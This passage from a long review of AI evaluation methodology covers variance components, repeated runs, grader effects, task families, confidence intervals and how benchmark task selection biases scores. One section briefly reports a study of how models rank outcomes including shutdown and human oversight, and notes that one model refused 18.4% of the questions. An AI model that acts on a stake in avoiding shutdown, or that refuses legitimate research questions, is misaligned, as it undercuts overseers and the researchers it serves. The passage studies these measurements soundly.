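| GAIA level 3 (26 tasks) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50 tasks) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

A share of 0.774 means that a single run is fairly good at separating the tasks that are easy for GPT-5 from those that are hard for it. When the result is used to make a claim about the whole domain, a high share means that most of the error comes from the choice of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high share as a sign of a reliable evaluation, and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the share rises too. That advice doesn't follow, because the share measures how well runs tell tasks apart. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate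 of the eight setups tested and had the lowest share. Each analysis also covers only one model, so it can't distinguish generally hard tasks from tasks that don't suit that model, or show how reliable a ranking is.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied rankings directly by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same questions. Random variation between runs usually contributed more error than the model-by-task interaction. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from runs. It was about a sixth of the standard error from runs for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks.

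Wang suggests that the pattern is so regular because language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they tend to solve the same problems. If so, the pattern should be strongest for closely related models, and averaging over runs is especially valuable when comparing them. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over runs reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six setups of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a gain of two points would take about nine runs per task, and detecting a gain of one point would take about 36.

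In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of an agent's whole configuration. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. They tested 432 configurations, which varied in information, reasoning, self-checking, time and model size, and ran each five times on each of four tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the score variance was between repeated runs of the same configuration. How much the agent knew about the task in advance affected scores more than model size did, which suggests that weak elicitation could hide a good deal of ability. For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, the time limit mattered even more. The study had too few tasks to estimate how much the choice of tasks matters.

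*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports a much smaller figure, with repeats accounting for 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance. This figure covers only shifts that raise or lower all of a system's scores on a benchmark together in one repeat. Luck on individual tasks is part of the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance. The two studies use similar words for different quantities, so their results are compatible.

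### Models and complete agents

Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. When they treated each combination of model and scaffold as a fixed system, the coefficient for ranking the systems was between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models themselves, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks. Their estimates of how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. At the low end, two evaluators could rank the same models quite differently just because they used different scaffolds.

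The nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each, so even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected coefficient for a claim about agent tasks in general from 0.44 to 0.75. Under the study's statistical model, this gain is possible only if AI models' relative strengths differ from benchmark to benchmark, as they did in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

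The dataset contains few repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so the analysis can't separate luck from the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and task. Hardy and colleagues also count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranks models on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing computer commands. Its confidence intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks, and they clearly separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 runs of 17 models under six scaffolds and estimated that the fit between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the intervals also accounted for this fit and for the sampling of tasks, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

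### Graders

When language models grade the answers, the choice of grader can contribute most of the variance in a benchmark score. Messing had three models grade 141 responses to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the work. Differences in how strict the graders were contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses contributed another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from graders reacting differently to the wording of the grading prompt, while the wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. When any one grader was removed, these grader effects together contributed between 68% and 83%.

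On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions scored with an answer key rather than a grader, differences between questions contributed about 80% of the variance of the average, and differences between prompt wordings contributed 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording from this analysis. It didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off as a result. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. The small share for prompt wording therefore holds only when the prompts considered are all competently written.

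Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench ten times each and then had the same five models grade every answer from 1 to 10. Their components for GPT-5.2 show why a grader can dominate an average without dominating individual scores:

| Source | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the average, with 80 questions, one run and one grader | Share |
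|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 | 39% | 0.0079 | 2% |
| Run | 0.076 | 5% | 0.0010 | Under 1% |
| Grader | 0.339 | 21% | 0.3390 | 96% |
| Remainder | 0.564 | 35% | 0.0071 | 2% |

Averaging over 80 questions divides every variance component by 80 except the grader's, because the same grader marks every question. The grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the average score for each of the five models. This figure describes the scores themselves, but the choice of grader also affected the ranking. Three different models came first, depending on the grader, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which the full panel ranked last, tied for first when it graded itself. With five gradings per question, using a single grader produced a different winner from the panel's in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 20% when the graders took turns.

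*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used 350,000 gradings of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) by nine graders to estimate the interaction between system and grader, which can change rankings. Differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on questions from Arena-Hard. With a single grader and unlimited questions, the coefficient for MT-Bench would level off at 0.600. This ceiling would be 0.798 if only the six current models counted as possible graders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when graders chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, but systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

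Anand also describes how stored responses can distort measurements of a grader's consistency. The service that relayed requests to the models initially returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, so the graders looked perfectly consistent.

### Question formats and measured preferences

Question format can affect results as much as the grader does. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* measured how eight models ranked 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. It used five question formats, with five repeats of each. Some formats asked the model to choose between two outcomes, some looked for the point at which it would stop accepting a drawback, and one asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

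Differences between models' orderings accounted for about a fifth of the total variance, and 87.6% of that fifth changed with the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 36.5% or less in 95% of cases, so the result isn't a by-product of noisy estimates. The overall generalizability coefficient was 0.348, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The coefficient also varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight and zero for the deletion of a model's weights.

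Missing answers limit the study. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to be included in the analysis. One of them was Claude, which refused 18.4% of the questions. Two of the five formats also produced almost identical results, so the study effectively tested fewer than five.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern when 16 models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. The study analyzed the gap between each model's ratings and how much the pupils learned. The choice of model explained about 7% of the variance in this gap and the choice of prompt about 2%, although the interval for prompts reached 58%. The largest identified shares, 19% and 14%, came from interactions involving both the model and the transcript.

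### Comparison with tests of people

Before language models existed, psychometricians had found large interactions of this kind between person and task in performance assessments, in which students carry out practical tasks (Shavelson, Baxter and Gao, 1993). Brennan's two coefficients for the California science test, 0.73 and 0.98, give an idea of the size. The gap of 0.25 is the student-by-task component averaged over five tasks, so the full component is 5 × 0.25/0.73, or about 1.7, times the student component.

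In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the model-by-benchmark component was more than ten times the model component. This differs from the California result partly because the California tasks all tested science, whereas the four safety benchmarks measure different properties, and a model can be truthful but still biased. The five models also performed at very similar levels overall, which made the model component small and any ratio to it large.

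Graders seem to be a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in the California test, where rater disagreement and all other noise together made up only 2% of the variance relevant to ranking. Better instructions might reduce the difference. When Anand replaced a generic grading guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3.

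Wang points out that a model, unlike a person, can completely forget a question and answer it afresh. Evaluators can therefore use repeated runs to separate a model's real strength on a task from luck, which the PISA data did not allow.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The headline figures refer to different objects and have different denominators:

| Evaluation | Object of measurement | Reported share | Share of what |
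|---|---|---|---|
| Four safety benchmarks | A model's overall safety | 59% from model-by-benchmark | Random variance in an analysis of 80 averages |
| GAIA level 1, GPT-5 | A task | 77% from tasks | Variance of single runs by one model |
| Scientific agent tasks | An agent's configuration | 54% from runs | Variance among genuine attempts |
| AILuminate | The average safety score | 43.8% from graders' strictness | Variance of the average |
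| AI preferences | A model's ordering of outcomes | 87.6% from question format | Variance that distinguishes models |

Even the same data can produce very different shares of variance, depending on how they are analyzed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the model-by-benchmark interaction was 59% of the random variance in the analysis of averages but 1.9% of the variance in individual responses, most of which came from differences between questions and from chance. The shares also depend on which models are included. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the share of variance between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% on three of the four sets of questions. The table therefore does not show that question formats matter more than graders, or graders more than runs.

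Two findings recur despite these differences. First, interactions between the model and other facets are often larger than the lasting differences between models. Second, the error in an average or a ranking tends to come from whichever facet the evaluator sampled least, whether that is four benchmarks, two or three scaffolds, one grader or five question formats. This is expected because evaluators usually have far more tasks than scaffolds or graders.

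None of these studies decomposed the scores of a dangerous-capability suite, so their figures can't simply be carried over to one. A hacking test that a program can grade doesn't need a language-model grader, but its scores still depend on the tasks, the scaffold and the elicitation effort. If every model failed every task, all the variance components would be zero and no coefficient could be calculated.

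## How many tasks does a claim need, and when do repeated runs stop helping?

With a D study, an evaluator can compare designs before paying for any of them. The invented example had variance components of 0.010 for models, 0.080 for tasks, 0.060 for model-by-task and 0.050 for runs. With n_t tasks and n_r runs per task, the standard error of one model's level over the domain is

√[(0.080 + 0.060 + 0.050/n_r) / n_t]

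| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per model | Standard error of a model's level | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.9 points | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.1 points | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 6.0 points | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.9 points | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 4.3 points | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.1 points | 0.95 | 0.91 |

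Starting from 40 tasks with 5 runs each, doubling the tasks cuts the standard error from 6.1 points to 4.3, while doubling the runs barely changes it. Either change adds 200 runs per model. The number of tasks divides all three variance components, but the number of runs divides only the run-to-run variance of 0.050, which five runs have already reduced to 0.010.

An evaluator can also start with the precision or reliability a claim needs and calculate how many tasks to use. With five runs per task, a standard error of 3 points requires 167 tasks, and a standard error of 1 point requires 1,500. A dependability coefficient of 0.90 requires 135 tasks, but a generalizability coefficient of 0.90 requires 63, because it concerns only rankings, which the task component doesn't affect.

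To tell two models apart, the evaluator needs to know how much the gap between them varies from task to task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives this formula for the number of tasks that will detect a true gap of δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

n_t = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one task. In the guide's illustration, V is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks. In the invented example, V is 2 × (0.060 + 0.050/5) = 0.14, so detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,220 tasks. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 110, which is more than many agent benchmarks have.

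More tasks also stop helping once another facet contributes most of the error. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with two scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues projected that unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models only from 0.148 to 0.153. Running all nine benchmarks in their study in full cost more than $47,000, but their D study projected that a balanced selection of tasks would have been about as reliable for $19,000. Using 14 tasks from each benchmark would have given a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144.

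### Splitting a budget between tasks and runs

The table ignores the cost of writing a task, which can be much higher than the cost of running it. Suppose a new task costs c_t and a run costs c_r. A budget B then buys B/(c_t + n_r c_r) tasks, and the error variance of a model's level is

(A + σ²(r)/n_r) × (c_t + n_r c_r) / B

where A is the task-related variance, σ²(t) + σ²(mt). When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on the number of runs. One is A × c_r × n_r, which grows with more runs because they use up money for tasks. The other is σ²(r) × c_t / n_r, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

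best n_r = √[(c_t / c_r) × (σ²(r) / A)]

If a task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task in the example is √(100 × 0.050/0.140), or about 6. On the same budget, 3 or 12 runs per task would make the standard error only about 1% larger, but a single run would make it about 10% larger.

The cost ratio depends on how many models will take the test, because the same tasks can be used for every model but each model needs its own runs. With ten models, adding one run per task means ten more runs on each task, so the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the best number of runs per task falls to about 2. If the evaluator already has a large pool of finished tasks, c_t is zero and the best design is to run each model once on as many tasks as the budget allows.

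In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula and measured the variances it uses. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs for each. The run variance was 0.28 times the task variance. At that ratio, repeated runs become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

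Repeating some tasks also lets the evaluator separate run variance from task variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each task in a pilot two or three times, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks.

### How often repeated runs agree

Compared with one run per task, unlimited runs can reduce the variance of a domain estimate by a factor of at most 1 + σ²(r)/A. In the invented example this limit is 1.36, so the standard error can fall by at most 14%. The limits that Zhou and colleagues measured ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Repeated runs could narrow the interval by up to 14% for the median model and up to 23% for the model with the highest limit.

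These limits are low because most tasks were either nearly certain passes or nearly certain failures. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes a hypothetical benchmark in which the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The limit there is 3, and a second run would remove a third of the variance. Zhou and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.3 for most models. They caution that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would leave more random variation for repeated runs to average out.

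Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the tasks in the even-spread benchmark are true-or-false questions and the evaluator sets the temperature to zero, so the model always gives its likelier answer. The run variance disappears, but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for a single run before the change. The evaluator gains no precision, and repeated runs no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

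Software agents show similar agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a software task AI models can complete. The data cover 26 models and 228 tasks, usually with several runs of each model on each task. In 83% of the model-task pairs, every run had the same result. Some of this agreement is expected under any theory, because very easy and very hard tasks produce unanimous results. But if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, and runs were independent, only about 60% of the pairs would have been unanimous. The excess suggests that a model's success depends on features of the particular task, which are the same on every run. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give each run less weight when a pair has many runs.

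METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the same pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon (the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time) was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

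A seventh run per task would add little. For a rough estimate, suppose each run on the mixed third of the tasks were a coin toss and the other results were certain. The task variance would be 0.167 and the run variance 0.083. After six runs per task, even unlimited further runs would narrow the interval for new tasks of this length by only about 4%.

### Claims about a fixed set of tasks

Repeated runs are much more useful when the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, because run variance is then the only source of error. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, then repeated the test in a separate session. The agent solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Over all eight runs per task, it never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10. The standard error for the score on these 128 tasks was about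 1 point per session. The same figures imply a standard error of about 3 points for a claim about new tasks, even if the 128 tasks are independent.

Detecting small differences on a fixed set of tasks can still take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared combinations of coding agent and model by their prediction accuracy on held-out data. If two agents used the same model and each was run three times, the weaker agent would come out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

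Evaluators can estimate the benchmark average more precisely with the same number of runs by giving more runs to the tasks where results vary most. They don't know in advance which tasks those are, and finding out uses up runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) estimates each task's variance from early runs and uses those estimates to allocate the rest. With an average of 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with giving every task the same number of runs. The gain would be much smaller for a claim about the domain, because variation between runs contributes little of the error.

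Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, distinguish getting the right score from knowing that it is right. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 tasks but can do only 1,100 runs in total. If the model always gets the same result on the same task, one run per task gives exactly the same score as all 4,400 runs. But the evaluator can't know this without repeating some tasks. Their method therefore runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, and uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to set the width of the interval.

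Cheng and colleagues prove that when repeated runs of a task agree, repeating some tasks can make the interval shrink faster as tasks are added. With one run per task, the width of a guaranteed interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves the width. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, quadrupling them cuts the width to about a quarter. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals than random sampling of runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The guarantee applies only to the planned runs on those tasks, not to other tasks.

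### Task families

Tasks in the same family, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one code repository, can repeat one another just as runs do. If every family has *k* tasks and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. It equals the actual number of tasks divided by the design effect. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, an average of 2.9 per family. If the correlation within families were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 1.9 × 0.5 = 1.95, and the 228 tasks would be equivalent to about 117 independent ones. Intervals that treated the tasks as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

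The 0.5 is an assumption, but measured values give some idea of what is plausible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns here convert its ratios, treating all clusters in a benchmark as equal in size:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective questions | Implied correlation |
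|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would give the same precision) is far smaller. With a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, METR's tasks would have an effective sample size of about 192.

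Unequal family sizes lower the effective number of tasks, because large families contribute many correlated pairs. If 40 of METR's families had one task each and the other 39 had four or five, a within-family correlation of 0.5 would leave about 88 effective tasks, compared with 117 if the families were equal in size. Giving tasks from large families less weight can offset this, but it also changes what the score estimates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a randomly drawn task, while weighting families equally estimates performance on a task from a randomly drawn family. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size.

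Adding tasks to existing families also has a limit. If tasks in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tasks would stay below 79/0.5 = 158 however many METR wrote for its 79 families, and only new families could raise that limit.

The same formula covers repeated runs, because the runs of one task are a family. Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744 between runs of the same problem, so the 495 results from five runs on each of 99 problems carry about as much information as 124 independent results. Treating all 495 as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems.

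### Small benchmarks and very high success rates

Few benchmark reports included error bars when Evan Miller of Anthropic published *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in November 2024. Miller recommended confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution. Four months later, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warned in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that these intervals are often too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

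In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, the usual formula, which relies on a normal approximation, gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it passes or fails all 20, the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which standard software includes, runs from 76% to 99% for the same 19 passes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, or a simple Bayesian interval, for independent tasks. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few clusters. Of the methods they compared for clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Evaluators should therefore not rely on the normal approximation for a benchmark with 20 task families, even if it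 has several hundred tasks.

Claims about very high reliability need even more tasks, because failures are rare. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work estimated in January 2026 that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That figure matches a standard calculation. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tasks in a row, so an evaluator needs about 300 straight passes to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%. With a single failure, the evaluator would need more than 470 tasks. If the tasks came in families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, it would take about 600 tasks to match 300 independent ones.

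Another, more practical reason METR asks for diverse tasks is that a narrow set may leave out the kind that the model would fail in use. The share of broken or wrongly graded tasks also has to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Adding more tasks would not correct this if they were broken at the same rate.

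### What a finite test can prove

Some claims can't be established by any realistic number of tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves results about claims that a model performs well on average and claims that it follows a rule without exception.

Random sampling can estimate a model's average score over one domain regardless of the model's internals. The number of tasks needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the domain. An estimate within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 385 independent tasks. If the claim covers several environments, such as different industries or types of attack, the number also depends on how much they overlap. When they have nothing in common, the evaluator has to sample each one separately, so ten environments take roughly ten times as many tasks. Wu and colleagues show that estimating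 only the worst of the ten takes no fewer tasks, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one that is.

When the environments do overlap, one sample can serve them all. The evaluator draws tasks from a shared mixture and, for each environment, gives extra weight to the tasks that are more common there. The number of tasks needed is then proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where *m* is the number of environments, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best single mixture covers the environments. If no environment contains any task more than twice as often as the mixture does, V is at most 1. The number of tasks then grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments, and Wu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable.

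A claim that a model is always right is different. Suppose the domain has 2ⁿ possible tasks, and an evaluator who can run T tests wants to know how many tasks the model fails, to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do this for every model if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of possible tasks, even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results.

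The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 neighboring tasks, placed at random in the domain. The evaluator's tests have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, both models pass every test, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both, but no estimate is within M of both true failure counts, zero and 2M + 1. Knowing that the model is a fairly small circuit doesn't help, because a small circuit can produce such a block of failures.

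There are roughly 2⁴⁰ possible sums of two numbers below about a million. An evaluator could run 137 million tests on these sums and still not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails 2,001 of them. The flawed model would fail fewer than two sums in a billion, so any claim about its average accuracy would be unaffected. The theorem matters for claims that something never happens, including the claim that a model never succeeds at a harmful task.

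The exception is when the evaluator knows how a model's behavior on some tasks constrains its behavior on others. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd or even number of selected input bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so an evaluator who knows that the model computes some parity function can detect a wrong one 99.9% of the time with ten random tests. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models, but they have proved it only for circuits.

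## How are benchmark tasks chosen, and how does the choice shift scores?

Calculations of how many tasks are needed to support a claim assume that the evaluator draws them at random from the domain, but benchmark developers seldom do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their tasks, and only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the domain into parts and draws tasks at random from each.

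The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a screening by a language model cut these to 522. After reading those, 29 specialists excluded another 77 and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

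The share of benchmarks that used convenience samples is especially uncertain. The paper gives it as 27.0% in its recommendations, but its results add that 27.0% to a separate 12.3% that used convenience sampling exclusively, for a total of 39.3%. More often, developers defined a space of tasks and picked from it by judgment (55.2%) or kept tasks that met a stated rule (46.2%). Many combined methods, so the figures overlap. The usual confidence intervals require every task in the domain to have a known chance of selection, which neither picking by judgment nor applying a rule provides.

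Nearly half of the benchmarks (47.5%) used synthetic examples to increase their size. This adds tasks without necessarily covering more of the domain. If a developer shows a language model 50 problems and asks for 1,000 more like them, the new problems will probably leave out whatever the 50 left out. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that graders can agree perfectly on such tasks, so checking their agreement won't reveal what the tasks leave out.

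Choosing tasks non-randomly doesn't bias scores if the selection rule is unrelated to whether the model passes. For example, picking tasks by the first letter of their titles would probably be fine. But most of the rules developers use are related to success, and some raise scores while others lower them.

### Rules that tend to raise scores

Exam questions are easy to reuse because they come with reliable answers, but examiners wrote them for people. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. LiveBench, a general benchmark built from recent material, includes AIME problems, and a good score on them doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with larger numbers. This matters less for models that can run code to do the arithmetic.

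The 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 popular public Python projects. The benchmark includes only repairs that came with tests able to confirm the fix, and human reviewers removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The remaining tasks use well-documented, well-tested code, much of which models have probably seen in training. A company's private code may lack good documentation and tests, and models may not have seen it in training.

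Automatic grading restricts a benchmark to tasks whose results a program can check. In a January 2026 note from METR, one of the main researchers on its time-horizon work explains why this favors models. AI companies can turn any task that a program can grade into a training exercise that rewards the model for passing, so models get extensive practice at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Benchmark developers who want gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard.

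Tasks chosen for easy grading can also have graders that are too simple. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten agent benchmarks it examined. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents that did nothing passed 38%. A grader that checks only the final state of the booking records will pass an idle agent whenever the right response was to leave the records unchanged.

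A model given a self-contained task doesn't have to find out what someone wants. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, uses such tasks. It excludes those that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. The prompt supplies the full context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. In a side experiment, models performed worse when given less context, which suggests that making tasks self-contained raises scores.

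Public tasks can also leak into training data after the developer has chosen them. Models then do better on the benchmark's tasks than on others that were equally hard to begin with. In one well-documented case, researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on the new problems, and Bean and colleagues consider leakage the likely reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges a similar concern about old software vulnerabilities in hacking tests.

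### Rules that tend to lower scores

A benchmark is little use for comparing leading models if they all do well on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were tightly bunched. Developers therefore design tasks with future models in mind. According to the METR researcher, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but the researcher accepts that there could still be selection bias.

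Building a benchmark only from tasks just beyond current models lowers scores at first and can raise them later. Suppose that models can already do 50% of the tasks in a domain, that 20% are just beyond them, and that 30% are far beyond them. The benchmark score starts at 0%. If models can do all of the tasks in the benchmark two years later but none of the harder ones, the score rises to 100%, while the share of the domain's tasks that they can do rises from 50% to 70%.

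Some developers test candidate tasks on a model, then remove or rewrite those that are too easy. APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote them, and the review process used language models to make them harder. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) could not determine how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work.

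A filter can be legitimate if it matches the claim the benchmark is meant to support. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tests whether search systems can find a passage of Danish or Polish law whose relevance is clear only from another passage it refers to. Jalocha and Michelsen discarded questions that a baseline system could answer without the other passage. This removed tasks outside their narrow domain, though imperfectly. In a random sample they checked by hand, about 80% of the questions targeted the right passage and needed the extra context. The best system put the right passage among its top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions. This figure estimates performance on questions that depend on cross-references, and would underestimate performance on legal search in general if other questions are easier.

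### How a small correlation causes a large error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error from non-random selection in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), a paper about surveys and large datasets. Applied to a benchmark, it is

bias = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

The bias is the model's score on the chosen tasks minus its score over the whole domain. Here *f* is the fraction of the domain's tasks in the benchmark, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the domain. The correlation ρ is measured across all tasks in the domain, between whether a task was chosen and whether the model solved it, with each recorded as 1 or 0.

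The formula is an identity, so it holds for any benchmark and any selection rule. It comes from writing the covariance between being chosen and being solved in two ways. The covariance equals *f* times the difference between the average over the chosen tasks and the average over the domain. It also equals ρ × σ × √[f(1 − f)], because √[f(1 − f)] is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for the chosen fraction *f* of tasks and 0 for the rest. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *f* gives Meng's formula.

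Suppose that a domain has 10,000 tasks, that a model would solve half of them, and that a benchmark contains 100. Then *f* is 0.01, √(0.99/0.01) is 9.95, and σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.05,

bias = 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

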